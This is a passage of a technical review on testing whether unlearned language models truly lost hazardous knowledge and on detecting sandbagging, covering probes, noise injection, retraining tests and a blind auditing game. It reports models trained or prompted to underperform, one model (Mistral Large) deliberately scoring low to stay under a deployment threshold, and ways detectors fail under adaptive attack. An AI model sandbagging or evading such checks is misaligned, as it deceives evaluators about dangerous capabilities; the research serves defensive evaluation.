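A version of RMU with extra training to make it more robust did even worse, scoring below chance in every category. Nobody had told this model to underperform, and the questions were harmless. The model may have tended to pick the new option, which was always wrong. This is another way a model can score below chance without deliberately underperforming, and shuffling the options wouldn't reveal it.

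Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with nine unlearning methods in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, and all nine were vulnerable. The three methods that scramble activations, including RMU, lost an average of 23.3% of the original model's accuracy, and the six that train the model against unwanted answers lost an average of 43.3%. They compare the effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model during training. Unlearning repeatedly pairs certain words with disrupted activations, so the model learns to produce the disruption whenever those words appear, whatever the question is about.

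Adding a little random noise to the activations for ordinary text during unlearning partly fixed the problem. On average, this recovered 66.3% of the lost accuracy for the first group of methods and 51.7% for the second, while WMDP scores stayed about the same. So a model can become much less sensitive to a single word and still score low on hazardous questions. Failing the reverse check shows that an unlearned model's errors can come from a trigger, but neither passing nor failing it proves whether the hazardous knowledge is still there.

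The unlearning method ECO was triggered by the wording of a subject heading rather than by hazardous words. ECO leaves the model unchanged, but uses a classifier to detect prompts about forbidden topics and then corrupts those prompts. The standard test software puts a heading with the subject's name before each question. Many of the harmless subjects have "college" in their names, while the WMDP subjects don't, and Thaker and colleagues found that ECO's classifier had learned to rely on this difference. It sorted the questions perfectly with the heading in place, but was right only 37% of the time without it. ECO's low reported hazard score therefore depended on a heading that no ordinary user would type.

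ECO also failed when Thaker and colleagues put two questions in one prompt, the first about an invented author to be forgotten and the second about one to be remembered. In their example, ECO answered both correctly. A model trained to decline questions about the authors to be forgotten refused both. A model that had never been trained on the first question's subject made up an answer to that question and answered the second, which is how real absence of knowledge should look.

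### False "I don't know" answers

Some researchers treat "I don't know" as a sign of successful unlearning, because an honest model that had lost its knowledge of a topic would give that answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked about the same WMDP biology material in several ways to check whether such answers could be trusted.

The first comparison was between open questions and multiple choice. One method trains a model to reply that it doesn't know. On Zephyr-7B, this produced many refusals of open questions but left multiple-choice accuracy high. On a second model, refusals rose from 5.9% to 15.0%, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, from 71.1% to 70.7%. The claims of ignorance were mostly false, since the model could still pick the right answers. The experiments with WMDP's options removed showed that refusal training has the same effect, but a model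 that refuses at least doesn't claim to lack the knowledge.

The second check was a follow-up question. Whenever a model said it didn't know, Gu and colleagues asked whether it was really sure that it didn't know, and calculated the share of refusals that survived:

consistency = questions refused in both rounds / questions refused in the first round

They tried this on a Zephyr-7B model that had gone through RMU and was then trained to say "I don't know". It refused 63.4% of the questions in the first round but only 26.2% in both rounds, so its consistency, the share of first-round refusals it repeated in the second, was 41%. Gu and colleagues call such refusals superficial.

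That is a fair description of the behaviour, but it is little evidence of what the model knows. A model that replies that it is not sure fails the check, even if it never gives the right answer, and many chat models give way when a user questions them. The team's own method, ReVa, also starts from an RMU model and trains it to refuse, but works on the model's activations instead of its words. The resulting model was 75% consistent, although its multiple-choice accuracy was about 31%, as low as expected after RMU. How firmly a model sticks to "I don't know" therefore appears to depend a good deal on how it was trained to say it.

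The third check is the most useful for hazard tests. Gu and colleagues gave each multiple-choice question a fifth option, E, for not knowing the answer. Several unlearned models chose it very often. The team then replaced the text of E with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. A model that chose E because it didn't know the answer should stop choosing it. The table shows the second model's results before and after two unlearning methods. NPO is the method SimNPO was derived from.

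| Model | Chose E when it said "I don't know" | Chose E when it was irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.1% | 2.4% |
| After NPO | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| After SimNPO | 57.2% | 57.2% |

The original model responded to the meaning of option E, but the unlearned models chose it equally often whatever its content, much like the models that tended to choose particular letters. In a further test on Zephyr-7B, the team placed the extra option at random positions. The NPO model then chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

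This control casts doubt on a more optimistic result in *Leak@k* (2025), which also added an "I don't know" option to WMDP's biology questions. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. The researchers took this as evidence that NPO effectively removes the knowledge. But they compared the probabilities of the option texts rather than the letters, so a preference for the letter E is less likely to explain their result than that of Gu and colleagues.

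But this way of scoring has a similar weakness. NPO makes technical text on hazardous topics improbable, while "Sorry, I don't know the answer" is an ordinary English sentence. It could score highest just because it is the only option without technical words, in which case a sentence about the weather would too. The NPO model in *Leak@k* also often produced gibberish, and the one that Gu and colleagues tested answered only 53 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 for the original Zephyr-7B. A model that damaged may well have lost some hazardous knowledge, but its choice of "I don't know" is poor evidence of it.

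### When rewording changes nothing

If a model scores much higher on one wording than on another, and a cooperative model doesn't, that is strong evidence of suppression. Equally low scores on both wordings are much weaker evidence of ignorance, because rewording can only expose suppression that depends on the wording. In the experiment that compared formal and casual wordings, the models had instructions to underperform on anything that looked like a test. If they had instead been told to answer wrongly whenever a question was about dangerous biology, as in the earlier WMDP experiment by van der Weij and colleagues, they would probably have scored equally low on both wordings even though they knew the answers.

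A capable model may also recognise a test however casual the wording is, particularly if it gets 200 questions on pathogens in a row. And a method that disrupts a model's activations on a whole subject can keep the score low in every version of the questions without erasing the facts. RMU's flat scores don't rule this out.

The result also depends on which rewordings the tester chose. If Jang and colleagues had tried only conversations, poems, simpler vocabulary and a German translation, ELM would have looked as robust as RMU. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) found that plain translations recovered supposedly forgotten facts about fictional authors in only 2.95% of cases, whereas more aggressive prompting recovered them in 73% to 84%. A flat result therefore shows only that the score is stable under the wordings the tester tried.

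## Reading internal states, adding noise, and a blind test of detection methods

If a score stays low no matter how a tester words the questions, the replies alone can't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or suppresses it every time. A tester who has the model's weights can also search its activations for the right answer or for signs of deception, or disturb the weights slightly and see whether the score goes up. These methods have done very well in studies that tested one method at a time, but they did much worse in a blind test where the auditors didn't know which models were underperforming.

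### Probes for the correct answer

A probe for the correct answer predicts the right letter from a model's activations, whatever letter the model gives. Li and colleagues used such probes to check an early form of RMU. They ran the unlearned models on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and recorded the activations at every layer. They then trained the probes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

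The probe calculates four scores, one for each letter, from weighted sums of the activations:

scores = W × h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer (4,096 numbers in Zephyr-7B), W is a grid of weights with one row per letter, and b is a list of four constants. The letter with the highest score is the probe's answer. Training adjusts only W and b, so the model itself doesn't change.

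Only the probe's accuracy on the held-out half is informative. The training half of the biology set has about 636 questions, far fewer than the 4,096 activations, so a probe could fit those questions perfectly even if the activations were random numbers.

On those questions, the probes scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, in both Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B. Li and colleagues concluded that their method had substantially altered the knowledge instead of just masking it. Even the small excess over 25% may be due to chance. With about 636 test questions, the standard error is 1.7 points, and if the layers were independent, the best of Zephyr's 32 layers would reach about 28.5% by luck.

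A probe that scores well needs a different check, because it may be using clues such as option length, which require no knowledge of biology. The same kind of probe can be trained on a model that never learned the material, such as one of those O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text. If the probe gets 45% on the suspect model and 44% on the filtered one, its score is almost no evidence that the suspect model has the knowledge. An untrained network with random weights is easier to obtain but makes a weaker comparison, because it can't process English and may not represent clues that any competent model would.

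The questions also need to be in the same format for both models. The activations just before a one-letter answer differ from those just before a written reply, so a probe trained on one format may fail on the other even if the model has the relevant knowledge.

### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A linear probe can only find information that is recoverable from a weighted sum of activations. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" when two activations have the same sign and "no" when they have opposite signs. The two activations together determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them is enough to recover it.

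A probe can also fail because of the prompt. Jang and colleagues found that probes of the ELM model did much better when irrelevant text came before the question.

The clearest case is ECO, which corrupts prompts on forbidden topics before the model reads them. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024), which introduced it, treats a probe accuracy of 25% as a sign of successful unlearning. But ECO doesn't change the model's weights, so all of the original knowledge is still there. A failed probe shows only that the model didn't receive a readable question.

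Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used a more powerful probe, which writes out an answer from the activations at a given layer instead of choosing among four letters. The team started with a copy of the model's own output layer, trained it on part of the material to be forgotten and tested it on the rest. In one example, models treated with three unlearning methods gave the year of a party in a news story as 2004, 2001 and 2000. The probe recovered the correct year, 2005, from an earlier layer of all three. The team reports that models unlearned on WMDP also retained substantial information, and that this probe recovers a lot of information from RMU models, where linear probes find little or none.

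They also give a mathematical reason why a model's output can hide what its activations contain. The output layer turns the final activations into a score for every possible token, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. If an answer is stored along a direction in the activations that raises all the scores equally, the output therefore reveals nothing about it. Under some assumptions about random variation, the team proves two bounds:

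I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

- S is the sensitive answer, C the text so far, Z the next token and R the final activations.
- μ_S is the average position of the activations along the hidden direction for each possible answer, and N(μ_S) measures how spread out these positions are.
- τ² is the random variation along that direction.
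- ε is how unequally the direction affects the token scores.

When ε is zero, the first bound is zero, so the output contains no information about the answer. The second bound doesn't contain ε, so the activations can still hold as much information as before.

The proof shows that a model's output can fail to reflect its knowledge, but not how often unlearning causes this. The experiments address that question, but they need a control. A copy of this model's output layer, used as a probe, has about 131 million weights, while the four-letter probe has about 16,000. A probe that large could learn some of the material during training and apply it to related test questions. To rule this out, a tester would have to run the same probe on a model that never saw the material.

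### Probes for deception

A deception probe looks for signs that the model is hiding something and doesn't need to find the answer. One common method is to tell a model to play an honest or a dishonest character, have it process true and false statements, and train a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The tester then applies the classifier to the model's replies on a capability test.

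The two probes should give different results for different causes of a low score. A model that knows the answer but refuses to give it should score high on the probe for the correct answer and low on the deception probe. A sandbagging model should score high on both. A model that underperforms through a trained reflex, without anything like an intent to deceive, might not trigger the deception probe.

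Researchers usually report a deception probe's accuracy as an AUROC or AUC, the probability that it rates a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work with scores of 0.96 to 0.999 on tests that included sandbagging, and a study in which the score fell from 0.94 to 0.57 on models that never stated their intentions in writing. The successful probes may have been reacting partly to the written intentions. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that such probes work differently from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

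The most demanding control is a harmless model with a similar training history. Soopal and colleagues trained small models to fail mathematics problems under certain conditions, then trained a probe to tell one of them from the original model. The probe achieved an AUC of 1.000, but it had learned to recognise extra training, so it also flagged 99% of the examples from two models that had gone through similar extra training and didn't sandbag.

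They then trained a probe to tell a sandbagger from a matched harmless model. It again scored 1.000 on that pair, but only 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489 on three new pairs made with the same recipe. The first two scores are far below 0.5, so the probe usually rated the harmless model as more suspicious. The team had decided in advance that a useful probe must work on at least four of five held-out training runs. A probe trained on several pairs worked on one, and adding more varied harmless models raised this to two. That is a poor result, even though the rule was slightly harsh because one of the five supposed sandbaggers barely underperformed.

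Soopal and colleagues also found that a detector based on the models' text lost most of its accuracy when the people building the models could respond to its results.

### Probes for test awareness

Some researchers look for signs that a model recognises a test, since it would need to do so to underperform only on tests. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate test prompts from ordinary use. Their chosen probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier using only prompt length and 0.598 for one counting special characters. The probe classified 94.2% of the prompts in a sandbagging dataset as tests.

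But tests look different from ordinary messages in more ways than length and punctuation. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the purpose of a prompt from its format, using Llama-3.1-8B and four sets of prompts: standard benchmark questions, ordinary user messages, user messages rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational prompts taken from a test of dialogue. The table shows the share of each set that two probes classified as tests. The standard probe learned only from benchmark questions and ordinary messages, while the paired probe learned from all four sets.

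| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe mostly detected the benchmark format. Rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect.

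*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the paired probe as recovering a genuine signal of context. That may overstate the result, because Devbunova tested the probe on new prompts from the same four sets, and it could have learned to recognise the sets themselves. Devbunova claims only that the usual probes can't establish whether models are aware of tests, not that they are unaware. The study covers one fairly small model and only linear probes.

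A standard test-awareness probe would probably flag nearly all WMDP questions in any model because of their format, so such a flag would be no reason to suspect that a low score was deliberate.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to undo sandbagging by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model answers. On 1,000 WMDP questions, the model scored 58.6% normally and 15.6% when told to underperform. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many parts with readable labels, recovered at most 25%. Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%.

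Recovering 25% of the 43-point gap raises the score from 15.6% to about 26%, which is roughly what random guessing would give. Steering may only have stopped the model from avoiding the right answers, without getting it to use what it knew. One of the better features, labelled as Japanese emoticons and cute text, raised the score to almost exactly 25%. The sentence in the prompt raised it to about 51%, which does require knowledge.

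### Adding noise to the weights

Training adjusts a network's weights to perform well, so random changes to them normally make it worse. But if a model is scoring below its ability, the changes may disrupt whatever is lowering its score before they damage its knowledge, and the score may rise. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to test for underperformance.

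They added a small random number to each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, measured the score at each step, and repeated the process five times with fresh noise. The result is the improvement ratio:

φ = m / b

Here b is the score without noise and m is the best score with any amount of noise. A ratio of 1 means noise never raised the score.

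The team tested eight models, from Mistral-7B and Microsoft's small Phi-3 models up to Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral Large. The main benchmarks were WMDP, MMLU, GSM8K (mathematics word problems) and a school science test. Most of the sandbagging models were instructed in the prompt to answer badly. Two were password-locked, meaning they were trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. The table shows the ratios on WMDP.

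| Model | Normal | Underperforming |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3-small | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.05 | 1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.05 | 2.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.05 | 2.58 |
| Mistral-7B, password-locked | 1.01 | 3.12 |

The underperforming version always had the higher ratio, though only slightly for Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-small. A simple classifier using only the ratio was right about 96% of the time on models it hadn't seen in training. Its accuracy was lowest, at 90%, for those same two models. With one round of noise instead of five, overall accuracy fell to about 85%.

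In one case, Mistral Large underperformed without being told to. It had instructions to do its best on mathematics problems, but it also read a developer's note saying that a score above 5% would prevent its deployment. It got 66.6% of 30 problems right, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to stay under the threshold. Two versions with added noise got all 30 right and didn't mention the note. Guessing can't explain this gain, because the problems had no answer options. But the underperformance disappeared, even without noise, when the team removed a short remark that the model's answers were being monitored.

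The ratios on multiple-choice tests are harder to interpret. Some of the prompts included an instruction to get most questions wrong. If a model scores 10% by avoiding the right answers, and noise makes it guess at random, its score will rise to 25%, a ratio of 2.5. This exposes the avoidance, but the below-chance score already did, and the ratio doesn't show how much the model knows.

A more serious gap for hazard scores is that the study included no model that scored low because it lacked the knowledge. It compared each underperforming model only with the same capable model behaving normally. Suppose a model guesses at random on 1,000 four-option questions and the noise reshuffles its guesses. Over five rounds of 100 noise levels, the best of its 500 attempts would score about 29% by luck, for a ratio of 1.17, nearly as high as that of the underperforming Llama-3-8B on WMDP. On a 100-question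 test, the best attempt would score about 38%, for a ratio of 1.5. A tester should therefore rerun the best-scoring noisy version on new questions before treating its gain as real.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one case of a model sandbagging without being instructed to, and that noise may damage the skills needed for harder tasks before it disrupts the sandbagging.

### Two teams and five models

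The UK AI Security Institute, with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested many of these methods together in December 2025. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests. A referee enforced the rules. The blue team wasn't allowed to try to identify the original models behind the five, and could compare them only with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be harmless.

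Two of the models were sandbaggers. Cedar did worse than it could on most of the tests, and Oak did so only on a set of computer security exercises. The other three were harmless decoys, and two of them had odd behaviors that didn't affect their scores. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the answer options, and Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a larger model.

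In the first phase, the auditors had 160 hours of working time to read transcripts, vary the prompts and inspect activations. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
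| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |

The auditors got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. The average squared error of their probabilities was 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, whereas giving every model 50% would have produced an error of 0.25. The rules may have increased these errors by rewarding extreme answers, since winning required at least 90% on every sandbagger and no more than 50% on every harmless model.

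### Results by type of method

The researchers tried ten methods across the game and the follow-up work. They tried those marked with an asterisk only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

| Type | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar and raised false alarms |
| Outputs only | Varying the prompt | Some harmless models gained more than Cedar |
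| Outputs only | Having the model write the user's messages | No more confessions from sandbaggers |
| Internal | Deception probes | Right about Cedar, with false alarms elsewhere |
| Internal | Sandbagging probes* | About as useful as deception probes |
| Internal | Noise in the weights* | Slightly larger gains in sandbaggers |
| Internal | Sparse autoencoders* | Some suspicious features, but unclear value |
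| Training | One correct demonstration of the same test | Restored both sandbaggers and raised some harmless models |
| Training | A demonstration of a different test | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training | Training against refusals | No gains |

The methods that used only outputs did worst. The auditors found no suspicious transcripts from Cedar, but they suspected Yew, partly because it repeated commands that had already failed. Yew behaved just like the small model they trusted, but they expected more of it because it looked bigger. Changing the prompt also misled them, because even irrelevant text could raise a harmless model's score.

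The deception probes gave the best evidence in the first phase. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on this. Baobab's double negatives had caused many false positives, and Maple had looked suspicious only because the auditors compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations. A larger, more varied set would have removed the suspicion. The auditors also checked each probe by telling the model to underperform and seeing whether its probe scores rose. Oak's scores didn't rise, so they set its probe aside instead of mistakenly relying on it.

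The noise test was much weaker here than in the study by Tice and colleagues. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the spread within each group. Models prompted to sandbag typically had a ratio of about 2.

Training on a correct demonstration worked best. For each test, the auditors took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version with the largest gain. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password, and the auditors raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They ran out of time to try the method on the one test where Oak was sandbagging. Later analysis showed that Oak would have gained about 35 points on that test, which would probably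 have revealed the sandbagging.

The method is less reliable at telling sandbaggers from harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on a graduate-level science test, so the auditors kept accusing it of sandbagging. The trusted Llama-3.1-8B also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most of the models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstration.

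Oak also gained 35 points from training, far more than it had been underperforming by, since its password raised its score on that test by only 13 points. A model's score after training is therefore a useful, cautious estimate of what it could do, but the size of the rise doesn't measure how much it was sandbagging.

The AI Security Institute's short project summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, describes this kind of training as a reliable way to eliminate sandbagging but a less reliable way to detect it. Elimination may be enough for a hazard score, because a developer can measure what a model can do without knowing why it scored low at first. But outside testers often can't train the models they test, and some open-ended tasks have no perfect answer to demonstrate. The Institute also argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other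 ways.

### Why the blind test went so much worse

In the noise study, every low-scoring model was a sandbagger, and each had a normal version for comparison. A method that partly detects low scores or unusual training can therefore look very accurate. The auditors had models that were weak or strange for reasons other than sandbagging, and they had no normal versions to compare them with. Soopal and colleagues found a 99% false alarm rate when they added harmless trained models, which suggests how much these test conditions matter.

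The sandbaggers also differed, in that most of those in the noise study were following an instruction in the prompt, while Cedar and Oak had been trained to underperform. A little noise may be enough to make a model stop following an instruction, and the much lower ratios for Cedar and Oak suggest that trained underperformance is harder to disrupt. But the two password-locked models in the noise study were also trained to underperform and had ratios of 3 and 5, so training can't be the whole explanation.

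The red team was also trying to win, whereas in an earlier practice game it had made only a token effort. In that practice game, the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models from its transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three harmless models. The auditors had only 40 hours of working time, a quarter of what they had in the first phase of the real game, so lack of time is unlikely to explain their later failure.

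Finally, the auditors had to decide which evidence to believe. In a study of a single method, the researchers know which models belong to which group, so they can report that a probe separated the two. The probe was also right about Cedar in the game, but the auditors could not confirm this and gave more weight to the transcripts, which were misleading.

The blind test also has weaknesses. Someone who flipped a coin for each of five models would get one or none right 19% of the time, so the first phase doesn't show that the methods are worse than guessing. Both sandbaggers came from the same original model, and none of the tests measured hazardous knowledge the way WMDP does. The red team played a malicious developer. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might have to work out in writing when and how to do it, as Mistral Large did, which could make it easier to catch. A developer checking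 its own model can also compare it with earlier versions and knows how it trained them, which would have immediately shown that Yew wasn't sandbagging.

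## Retraining tests and models that never learned the material

In the blind test, the auditors got their best results by training the suspect models. Further training can also help show whether a model that scores low after unlearning has lost the knowledge or only stopped expressing it. In a retraining test, a tester trains the unlearned model a little more and repeats the hazard test. The meaning of the new score depends on the training text.

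Suppose a model has been trained to unlearn baking and no longer picks yeast as the ingredient that makes dough rise. If a tester trains it on articles about railways and it then picks yeast again, it must have had the fact all along, because the articles couldn't have taught it. If it keeps failing until someone trains it on a page about yeast, it probably didn't have the fact. The result is harder to interpret if the tester uses a general cookery book, since the book might revive suppressed knowledge or teach the model enough to work out the answer.

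### Telling recovery from new learning

Many retraining tests use text on the topic the model was supposed to forget, so a higher score could come from recovered knowledge or from new learning. The same ambiguity applies to the result for Li and colleagues' RMU model, which regained its score after training on cybersecurity text. Other early studies measured how quickly the score came back, on the assumption that a model relearns material faster than it learns it the first time.

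Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that relearning speed has no reliable baseline, because testers don't know how much training a truly ignorant model would need to reach the same score. Some unlearning methods also deliberately slow further training, so a model treated with one of them could look ignorant when it is only hard to train.

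To solve this, they randomly divide the facts that a model was supposed to forget into five groups, retrain the model on four and test it on the fifth. The facts must be independent, so that learning some doesn't help with the rest. For example, learning when one treaty came into force doesn't help a model work out when a particular bridge opened. If the model's answers about the fifth group improve sharply, the retraining must have uncovered knowledge the model already had.

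The test is meant to estimate whether any information about the right answer remains in the weights. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. In a world where it dated from 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Deeb and Roger count the fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning would look the same in both worlds, apart from random variation:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

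Here θ is the model's weights before unlearning, U(θ) is its weights afterwards, Y is the right answer, and I is the mutual information between them. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so accuracy on the held-out facts serves as a proxy.

### What came back in 2024

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods (RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers) to Llama 3 8B. The facts were dates of 20th-century events and material from MMLU and WMDP. They filtered WMDP first because some of its questions rely on the same piece of information and others test a skill rather than a fact. For MMLU, they grouped the subjects into ten categories with little in common and held out a whole category for the test, so the retraining questions covered different subjects.

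They report a recovery rate:

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Giving the original model the same retraining corrects for general benefits, such as practice with multiple-choice questions. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of facts, as long as the model stayed good at other tasks. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released.

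The recovery rate is somewhat too high because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one scores 62% after retraining, the recovery rate is 89%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores leaves 37 of 45 points, or 82%. Without this correction, a model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of 36%. The correction doesn't change the conclusion that most of the knowledge had survived.

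Two further experiments checked the test using randomly generated names and years of birth. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out group after retraining on the other groups. That is a little above chance, but the researchers tried 36 combinations of training settings and training length, and the best of 36 results would reach about 30% by luck. Retraining therefore taught the model little or nothing about the held-out birthdays.

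For the opposite check, the researchers built a model that was certain to have hidden knowledge. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of them, leaving the layers that had learned them untouched. Its accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

After ordinary unlearning of the birthdays, RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that rate is about what a model that had never learned them would get. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in a short extra round of training are easier to remove than those learned during main training. Studies that use invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is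 on real hazardous knowledge.

A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the model still had the knowledge, but a low rate doesn't prove that the knowledge was gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. A tester may also stop before finding training settings that work. Deeb and Roger had to search a wider range of settings when they tested a method designed to resist further training, but the model eventually did as well as the original given the same training.

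The design also works only for separate facts. Nobody can divide the ability to write computer code into independent pieces and hold one back from the retraining, so the test can't show whether unlearning has removed a skill. This matters for cybersecurity, where much of the danger comes from skills.

### Twelve methods in 2026

In the most recent broad comparison, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then retrained nearly all of the resulting models on a small sample of the text used for unlearning. Each got the same amount of retraining, which makes the methods comparable.

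RMU again failed to remove much of the knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, it had lowered the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores on WMDP from about 54.5% to 26.5%, close to chance. Retraining brought the average back to 54.2%. Models tended to regain the most when the unlearning method had left them with the lowest hazard scores and little general damage.

The retraining text came from the hazardous topics, so this experiment can't separate recovery from new learning as cleanly as the held-out design. On Llama-3.1-8B, three methods had barely changed the model, and retraining raised its score by at most 0.6 points, which rules out a large general boost from the extra training. But these models still had the knowledge, so they had little to learn from the text. The study didn't include a model that had never learned the material, which would have been the right comparison.

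Even so, new learning is unlikely to explain the RMU result. The model would have had to learn, from a small sample of documents, almost exactly as much as it had known before across two large subjects. Recovery of the earlier knowledge is a simpler explanation, and it agrees with what Deeb and Roger found with held-out facts.

The largest model, Qwen3-32B, adds little evidence on this question. Ten of the 12 methods left its hazard scores about the same or slightly higher, so there was almost nothing to recover. The methods' settings may have been too weak for a model of that size.

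### Low scores from general damage

Gradient ascent is one of the oldest unlearning methods. Normal training adjusts a model to predict text better, and gradient ascent adjusts it to predict the text to be forgotten worse. It can bring a hazard score down to chance, but often by ruining the model. The table shows scores on WMDP and on unrelated MMLU subjects after unlearning. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.0% on WMDP and 65.7% on the unrelated subjects, and Zephyr-7B scored about 54.5% and 60.4%.

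| Model and method | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after retraining | Unrelated subjects after unlearning | Unrelated subjects after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 29.4% | 56.8% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent | 25.6% | 25.6% | 26.8% | 28.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent | 24.5% | 41.0% | 26.3% | 54.5% |

Retraining raised the RMU model's hazard score by 27 points without changing its score on unrelated subjects, so retraining undid something specific to the hazardous topics.

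Gradient ascent left Llama-3.1-8B unable to answer questions on any subject, and retraining didn't help. Its score on unrelated subjects shows that the model as a whole was broken. Its perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, also rose about 630-fold. A tester who looked only at the hazard score could mistake this damage for successful removal of hazardous knowledge, because the score was low and stayed low after retraining.

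The same method did similar damage to Zephyr-7B, but retraining partly repaired it. The score on unrelated subjects rose from 26% to 55%, and the hazard score also rose. Ataee and Triantafillou interpret this as the repair of a collapsed model rather than the return of the targeted knowledge.

Some hazardous knowledge may have survived as well, but we can't tell how much from the score of 41.0%. A repaired model can once again read the questions and use clues such as option length, so it could have regained many of its 16.5 points without knowing any of the hazardous material. Testing it on the guess-resistant biology questions would have helped settle this.

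### Control questions from neighbouring subjects

Tests on unrelated subjects can reveal that a model has collapsed, but an average over many subjects can hide damage close to the target, as it did when RMU damaged Zephyr-7B's knowledge of virology. A method meant to remove knowledge of cyberattacks might also remove knowledge of ordinary computer security. The hazard score would then be low partly because the model had lost the harmless basics that the hazardous questions build on.

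Ataee and Triantafillou therefore used the MMLU subjects college biology, virology and computer security as neighbours of the hazardous topics. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. ATU is one of the methods that left the model almost unchanged, and Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU.

| Questions | ATU | RMU | Adaptive-RMU | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 70% | 33% | 27% | 25% |
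| WMDP cybersecurity | 44% | 26% | 26% | 27% |
| College biology | 77% | 74% | 71% | 28% |
| Virology | 53% | 49% | 31% | 28% |
| Computer security | 82% | 58% | 32% | 28% |
| Unrelated MMLU subjects | 66% | 65% | 61% | 27% |

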